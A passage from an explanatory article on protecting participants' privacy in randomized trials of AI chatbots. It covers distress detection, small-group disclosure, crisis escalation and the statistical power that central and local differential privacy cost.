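The model's errors distort a trial's results most when they differ between the arms. Suppose 10 percent of people in each arm are distressed, but users of the warm chatbot describe their feelings more plainly, so the model detects 80 percent of distressed people in the warm arm and only 60 percent in the neutral arm. Even with no false alarms, it would flag distress in 8 percent of the warm arm and 6 percent of the neutral arm, and the warm chatbot would look harmful.

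To correct this, someone has to read some of the chats. Before assigning participants to an arm, researchers could ask whether trained staff may read their conversations, and then check a random sample from each arm among those who agree. If the sample showed detection rates of 80 and 60 percent, they would divide 8 percent by 0.8 and 6 percent by 0.6, and get 10 percent for both arms. The correction is imperfect because people who agree may write differently from people who refuse, but it is better than relying on unchecked labels.

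### Small groups and repeated totals

A minimum group size stops researchers from publishing an average for two people, but it doesn't prevent every disclosure. Suppose a table shows that all 25 participants over 70 in the warm arm had suicidal thoughts. The group passes a minimum of 20, yet anyone who knows that a neighbour was in it learns that he had suicidal thoughts. A minimum also fails if an operator can add 19 fake participants to a group containing one real person.

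Readers can sometimes work out a number that researchers have left out. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. The company doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. It might do so in a trial, because friends and relatives often know who took part.

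Frequent updates create the same problem as republishing an average after someone withdraws. If only one person finished between Monday and Tuesday, a monitoring committee that receives new totals every day could subtract Monday's total from Tuesday's and learn that person's score. Researchers should update totals only after a large batch of participants has finished, and check each planned table against all the others before publishing any of them.

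### If nobody reads the chats, who notices danger?

Researchers can't notice that a participant is planning to kill herself if their pipeline prevents anyone from reading her chats. Tools like Clio don't help, because they discard anything that only one person says. Tamkin and colleagues list this inability to find rare cases among Clio's basic limitations.

Inside an enclave, a model could check Ada's conversations for signs of danger and, if it finds any, show her a crisis line number without telling anyone else. This protects her privacy, but she may ignore the number. Alternatively, the enclave could release her name and the relevant messages to a clinician, who can phone her. False alarms would then expose some people's messages. If 2,000 participants have 20 conversations each and the model wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, a clinician will read messages from about 40 private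 conversations that show no danger.

In a trial that might make people suicidal, 40 needless readings are justified as long as participants agree to this beforehand. The clinician should see only the flagged conversation. In a trial of something as mild as a change in tone, showing participants the crisis number may be enough.

Researchers who look for signs of danger in conversations must also act on what they find. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, recounts that in June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI banned an account linked to the shooter for violent content, but a second account stayed active. Victims' families and the government of British Columbia are now suing the company for negligence. A research team could avoid such blame by not looking, but that would not protect anyone from harm. The team would also have less excuse than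 a company with a billion users, because it chose to give these particular people this chatbot.

A Certificate of Confidentiality can make it harder to get help for a suicidal participant. The University of Arizona's *Certificates of Confidentiality* (2021) reproduces NIH's sample wording for consent forms, which states that a certificate doesn't prevent legally required reports. But the law doesn't always require researchers to report that an adult is suicidal. When it doesn't, the wording of the certificate statute appears to forbid the team from giving the participant's name to anyone outside the research without her consent, even for medical treatment. The trial should therefore count its crisis clinicians as part of the research team and ask every participant at the start for permission to call the emergency services.

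## How much statistical power does differential privacy cost?

Exact averages can expose a participant. If researchers publish one average for 100 people and another after one woman withdraws, readers can work out her data from the two. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to whatever researchers publish. The noise also makes real effects harder to detect, so researchers have to recruit more people. They may need 5 percent more or 50 times as many, depending mostly on who adds the noise.

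A procedure M for publishing results is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results. Suppose Ada gave a loneliness score of 7, and D′ is the same data with her score changed to 2. At ε = 1, no published result can be more than e, or about 2.7, times as likely with one score as with the other. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 1.1 times, so readers learn almost nothing about which score she gave.

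Differential privacy limits only what Ada's own data reveal. Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that people can still draw conclusions about someone from general findings. If a trial shows that a warm chatbot makes most users lonelier, Ada's sister may suspect that it made Ada lonelier, but she could have suspected the same even if Ada had never joined the trial.

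### How much noise is enough?

The sensitivity of a statistic, Δ, is the most that one person's data could change it. Divide every loneliness score by 10, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Changing one person's score can then move the average of n people by at most 1/n. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x, drawn with probability density

(ε / 2Δ) × exp(−ε|x| / Δ)

Small amounts of noise are the most likely. If a change in Ada's score shifts the true average by Δ, the noise needed to produce any given result also shifts by Δ. The probability density of the needed noise then changes by a factor of at most exp(εΔ/Δ) = e^ε, which is the limit in the definition of differential privacy.

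The variance of this noise is 2(Δ/ε)². For the 100 people above, with ε = 1 for each published average, its standard deviation is only 0.14 points on the scale from 0 to 10. But someone who tries to recover the missing woman's score has to multiply the averages by 100 and 99, which also multiplies the noise, so the result will typically be off by about 20 points, twice the range of the scale.

Now compare two arms of n people, whose scores have a standard deviation of σ. Without noise, the variance of the difference between the two averages is 2σ²/n. Noise adds 2/(n²ε²) for each arm, so the total is

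2σ²/n + 4/(n²ε²)

Each person is in only one arm and can affect only that arm's average, so publishing both averages still satisfies the definition with the same ε.

If the standard deviation is 2 points out of 10, σ is 0.2. With 1,000 people per arm and ε = 1, the variance is 0.00008 from sampling plus 0.000004 from noise, an increase of 5 percent. The trial needs about 1,048 people per arm to bring the total back to 0.00008. The number of extra people per arm is close to 2/(σ²ε²), which is 50 here, whether each arm has 1,000 people or 100,000.

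These figures apply when everyone answers, the size of each arm is public, and researchers fix the range of scores in advance and already know σ. If they have to estimate σ from the same data, they must also publish a noisy sum of squares. Using half of ε for that leaves 0.5 for the averages and raises the required sample size to about 1,170 per arm.

*Differential Privacy for Clinical Trial Data* (Vu and Slavkovic, 2009) was among the first papers to work out such adjustments, for trials with yes-or-no outcomes. *Differentially Private Fisher Randomization Tests for Binary Outcomes* (Sun and Reiter, 2025) points to a way to recruit fewer extra people. One person can change the difference between two arms of equal size by at most 1/n, so researchers can add noise once, to the difference, instead of to each average. That halves the noise term and cuts the 48 extra people to about 24, but readers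 no longer learn the average in each arm.

### What if nobody may hold the answers?

So far we have assumed the central model, in which a trusted party holds the true scores and adds noise to the final statistic. In the local model, each participant's phone adds noise to her answer before sending it, so no researcher, hacker or court can get the true answer from the trial's records. Ohnishi and Awan note in *Locally Private Causal Inference for Randomized Experiments* (2023) that Google and Apple have adopted local privacy.

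The local model requires far more participants. A single score can change by its whole range, so its sensitivity is 1 and the noise has a variance of 2/ε². At ε = 1, the variance of each reported score rises from 0.04 to 2.04, which is 51 times as much. A trial that needed 1,000 people per arm therefore needs 51,000 under the local model, whereas the central model adds only about 50 people to each arm.

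A trial with 1,570 people per arm has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Central noise at ε = 1 lowers that to 79 percent. Local noise lowers it to about 7 percent, barely more than the 5 percent chance of a significant result when there is no effect.

For a yes-or-no question, a phone can use randomized response, sending the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, it sends the true answer 73 percent of the time. A single "yes" therefore proves little, since the phone would send "yes" 27 percent of the time even if the true answer were no.

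Randomized response does badly with rare outcomes, because nearly all the reported cases are false. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15 to 0.18 percent. After randomized response at ε = 1, the reported shares are 26.963 and 26.977 percent. For the usual 80 percent power, the number of people needed per arm is

7.85 × (0.19693 + 0.19700) / 0.0001386² ≈ 161 million

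instead of 287,000. The two arms would take up almost a third of ChatGPT's monthly users. With central noise, the trial would need only about 1,200 more people per arm than without any. The noise in the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 2 people, while the expected difference is 86 and ordinary chance already gives it a standard deviation of 31.

Better local methods help somewhat. Ada's phone could turn her score of 7 into a "yes" with probability 0.7, then apply randomized response to that answer. For scores near the middle of the scale, the trial would then need about 29 times as many people, rather than 51 times. But Ohnishi and Awan prove that, for ε up to 1, no local method can make the squared error shrink faster than in proportion to 1/(Nε²), where N is the total number of participants. Even with the best local method, halving ε therefore takes roughly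 four times as many people to keep the same error.

Researchers who use randomized response need to plan for both power and privacy. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) reports that common designs can provide too little of one or the other. IIT Guwahati's online calculator, *Differentially Private Randomized Response Design*, calculates the sample size needed for a chosen power and ε.

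If phones send their answers through secure aggregation and noise is added only to the total, a trial can get nearly the accuracy of the central model without trusting any single data holder. *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy* (2023) covers experiments of this kind. Facebook has used a related approach to measure the effects of advertising. *Privacy Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials* (2020) describes a protocol that computes results jointly on protected data, adds calibrated noise and can handle hundreds of millions of people per experiment, far more than a chatbot trial with a few thousand participants.

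### What uses up the budget?

Every result researchers publish about the same people reveals a little more about them. The values of ε add up under the rule of composition, so researchers often treat ε as a budget. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1.

If a trial's ten outcomes share an ε of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and its noise variance is 100 times what it would be at ε = 1. In the central model, with 1,000 people per arm, the total variance is then six times what it would be without noise. Giving all ten results the precision that 1,000 people per arm would provide without noise takes about 2,800 people per arm in the central model and about 5 million in the local one.

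Researchers can divide the budget unequally. If they give half to one main outcome, that outcome needs only about 1,170 people per arm, but the other nine will be too noisy to be much use. This is another reason to name the main outcome in advance. Near and Darais also describe variants of differential privacy that weaken the guarantee slightly and suit long lists of results better. For ten outcomes, these variants are no improvement on Laplace noise at ε = 1, but for a hundred, they can reduce the noise variance to about an eighth if researchers accept roughly a one in 100,000 chance that the limit of e^ε doesn't hold.

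Publishing results repeatedly reduces statistical power in the same way. If researchers report loneliness after each of four weeks, each report gets an ε of 0.25, and noise adds 80 percent to its variance instead of the 5 percent it would add to a single report.

Differential privacy reduces power more in subgroups because they are smaller. At ε = 1 and σ = 0.2, the noise increases the variance by a fraction of 50/n, where n is the number of people per arm. That is an increase of 0.5 percent with 10,000 people per arm, 50 percent with 100, and 100 percent with 50. A trial of people who use AI for company every day might need 63 people per arm to detect an effect of half a standard deviation without the noise, and about 96 with it. Separate results for men and women can each use the full ε because nobody is in both groups, but if the trial also publishes an overall result, it has to divide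 ε between that result and the subgroup results.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start of a trial can halve the number of participants needed, but it uses some of the privacy budget if researchers have to publish extra totals. They can avoid this by fixing the adjustment in advance. Suppose starting and final scores both range from 0 to 1, with the same spread and a correlation of 0.7. Each phone could subtract 0.7 times the starting score from the final score and send only the result. This removes about half of the variance, but the result can range from −0.7 to 1, so the sensitivity is 70 percent higher. At ε = 1 in the central model, the trial would need about 710 people per arm with both the adjustment and the noise, compared with 510 with only the adjustment and 1,048 with only the noise.

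### One person or one message?

A low ε means little until researchers say whether it protects each event or each user. Near and Darais illustrate the difference with an imaginary café that sold 632 drinks in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the noise hides only a single purchase, someone who knows about everyone else's purchases can still tell that she bought hundreds.

Chat logs pose the same problem. Noise that conceals any one message won't conceal that Ada writes about her divorce every night. If she also answers a loneliness question on 28 days, with ε = 1 for each answer, the guarantee for her as a person has ε = 28. Differential privacy then allows a result to be more than a trillion times as likely with her answers as with different ones.

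A trial should therefore protect each person's whole contribution. For daily questions, Ada's phone can average her 28 answers and submit one number, which has the same sensitivity as a single score. For conversations, researchers can count the people who ever mentioned loneliness instead of the messages that mentioned it. If they need to count messages, they have to cap how many each person can contribute, and a cap of 50 makes the noise 50 times as large as it is when counting people. The cap can also bias the comparison. If a warm chatbot turns more people into heavy users, the cap removes more messages from the warm arm and makes the difference between arms look smaller than it is.

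### Confidence intervals that include the noise

Researchers who ignore the noise will often find effects that don't exist. For one of the ten outcomes above, with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 people per arm, the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of 0.18 points on the 10-point scale, when it should be more than 0.4. If the chatbot has no effect on that outcome, an analyst who uses this formula will still report a significant effect about 38 percent of the time.

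She can avoid this by using the full variance, since ε isn't secret and anyone can calculate the amount of noise from it. When noise makes up most of the variance, she should also account for the fact that Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does.

Ohnishi and Awan tested intervals of this kind in simulations with 10,000 people, for treatment effects that could range from −1 to 1. In one version, each person separately disguised their answer and the arm they were in. In another, each person combined the two into a single number and added noise only to that. At ε = 1, the 95 percent intervals were 0.92 wide in the first version and 0.12 in the second, and both contained the true effect about as often as they should. Getting the same narrowing by recruitment alone would take about 60 times as many people. In most chatbot trials, the researchers assign the arms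 and know them, so participants don't need to use any of their ε to hide them.

At ε = 0.1, even the better version gave intervals 1.09 wide. A Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions, narrowed them to about 0.32. But its estimates were off by nearly 0.08 on average, when the true effect was about 0.1, and errors that large make the narrower intervals less impressive.

The same methods did no better on real data. Ohnishi and Awan reanalysed a Colombian trial of 5,240 students that tested whether cash payments improved school attendance. Without privacy, the standard estimate was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to 5.4. With local noise at ε = 1, the interval ran from −11.8 to 13.1, and at ε = 0.1 it covered every possible value, from −100 to 100.

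Sun and Reiter studied yes-or-no outcomes under the central model. They show that researchers shouldn't add noise directly to a p-value, because in the worst case one person's answer can change it by at least 0.5. Their preferred method adds noise to the number of people with the outcome in each arm, then calculates which p-values are plausible given those noisy counts. With 100 people in total and ε = 0.2, nearly every p-value remained plausible, so the results were almost uninformative. With 1,000 people and a difference of 10 percentage points, the range of plausible p-values was only 0.06 wide on average.

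They also applied the method to a trial of two aspirin doses with 15,076 patients. At every ε from 0.2 to 1, they found no evidence of a difference, the same conclusion as without noise. But this was an easy test, because the original p-value was 0.746 and noise amounting to a few patients could hardly have made it significant. A result close to the significance threshold would have been more informative. For such cases, the method lets analysts abstain and then use more ε on a second noisy count, which is sensible as long as participants have agreed to a maximum total ε.

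Outside researchers sometimes want a row of data for each participant, rather than a few averages, so that they can run their own analyses. *Improving the Variance of Differentially Private Randomized Experiments through Clustering* (Javanmard, Mirrokni and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) presents a method for this. A trusted holder of the data adds noise to the distribution of answers in each cluster of similar people within an arm. The holder then keeps some people's true answers and replaces the rest with random draws from their cluster's noisy distribution. Analysts correct for the replacements. The method loses less precision when the people in each cluster are more alike.

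The method gave more precise estimates than versions without clusters at the same level of privacy, both in simulated populations and on a network of 22,179 YouTube users with simulated outcomes. But it protects only the outcomes, not the clusters. Javanmard and colleagues were thinking of advertising, where clusters might be regions. In a chatbot trial, the most useful clusters might be people with similar depression scores, and publishing those clusters would reveal sensitive information. Researchers could protect the clusters too by using part of ε for them.

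More complicated analyses usually need more noise. Guha and Reiter, in *Differentially Private Estimation of Weighted Average Treatment Effects for Binary Outcomes* (2024), split the data into separate groups, estimate the effect in each and add noise to the combined result. Each person can affect only one group's estimate, but there are far fewer groups than people, so each estimate has more weight in the combined result than one person would have in a simple average. *PrivATE* (2025) deals with observational data, and *Differentially Private Average Treatment Effect Estimation by Propensity Score Blocking* (2026) estimates effects within blocks of people with similar chances of getting the treatment. A randomized trial can avoid most of this complexity because a simple difference in means is already a fair comparison.

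Differential privacy can greatly reduce the statistical power of some analyses of a trial. *Improving Privacy for Respondents in Randomized Controlled Trials* applied private methods to the data of a published trial and found that simple, robust ones gave strong protection but lost a lot of power. The small losses calculated above apply only if researchers publish a few results that they chose in advance.

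### Choosing ε

Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023) observe in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* that data holders struggle to choose ε because it is hard to tell what a given value means for the individuals in the dataset. Suppose a snoop knows every other participant's score and has narrowed Ada's down to 3 or 9, with a 10 percent chance that it is 9. The published results can multiply the odds that it is 9 by at most e^ε. The table shows how sure the snoop could become, and how many people per arm a trial with Laplace noise would need to match the precision of 1,000 per arm without noise, for one outcome with σ = 0.2.

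| ε | Highest probability he could give to a score of 9 | People per arm, central | People per arm, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 2,792 | 5 million |
| 0.5 | 15% | 1,171 | 201,000 |
| 1 | 23% | 1,048 | 51,000 |
| 3 | 69% | 1,006 | 6,556 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1,001 | 1,500 |

These are worst cases, and a real snoop would rarely know or learn so much. Near and Darais write that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, but experiments have found that values towards the upper end don't always protect people in practice. When NIST announced the final version of their guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

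For a large trial in the central model, a total ε of 1 or less is a sensible default, because raising it from 1 to 10 would reduce the sample by only 47 people per arm and give up almost all of the guarantee. In the local model, the same change would reduce the sample by 49,500 people per arm, so researchers will be tempted to make it. But at ε = 10 the noise on Ada's score has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points out of 10, so whoever collects the score will have a good idea of what she answered. A trial that advertises local privacy should therefore state its ε and whether that ε applies to each message or each person.

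### Can privacy wrong participants?

People who join a trial accept some risk so that others can learn from it. If noise keeps the trial from detecting the harm it was designed to find, they have taken that risk for nothing. Suppose a warm chatbot makes people lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations. A trial with 1,570 people per arm and local noise at ε = 1 would miss this effect about 93 percent of the time, and the company might cite the null result as evidence that its chatbot is safe. Restoring the power would require giving a possibly harmful chatbot to 80,000 people instead of 1,570.

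This is a good argument against local noise in a trial of that size, but a weak one against central noise, which lowers power by only one percentage point. An ethics board should ask for a power calculation that includes the noise. If the trial falls short, researchers can publish fewer outcomes, use secure aggregation or recruit more people. In a pilot with 50 people per arm, it may be better to publish one or two exact averages with participants' consent and keep everything else confidential. An exact average of 50 scores reveals little by itself, and noise at ε = 1 would double the variance.

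Privacy can also increase power if it makes people more honest. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965 because people gave evasive answers to embarrassing questions. If half of the participants with suicidal thoughts denied them in a survey, a trial would need about twice as many people to detect the same proportional rise. If a privacy guarantee led those participants to tell the truth, the trial would gain many times more power than it lost to central noise, though randomized response would still be far too noisy for an outcome that rare.

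The committee monitoring safety needs exact numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 could hide a real difference of three hospital stays between the arms, or make one appear where none exists. Researchers should also publish exact counts of serious events, and warn participants of this beforehand, because noise in the other results doesn't protect the few people in those counts.
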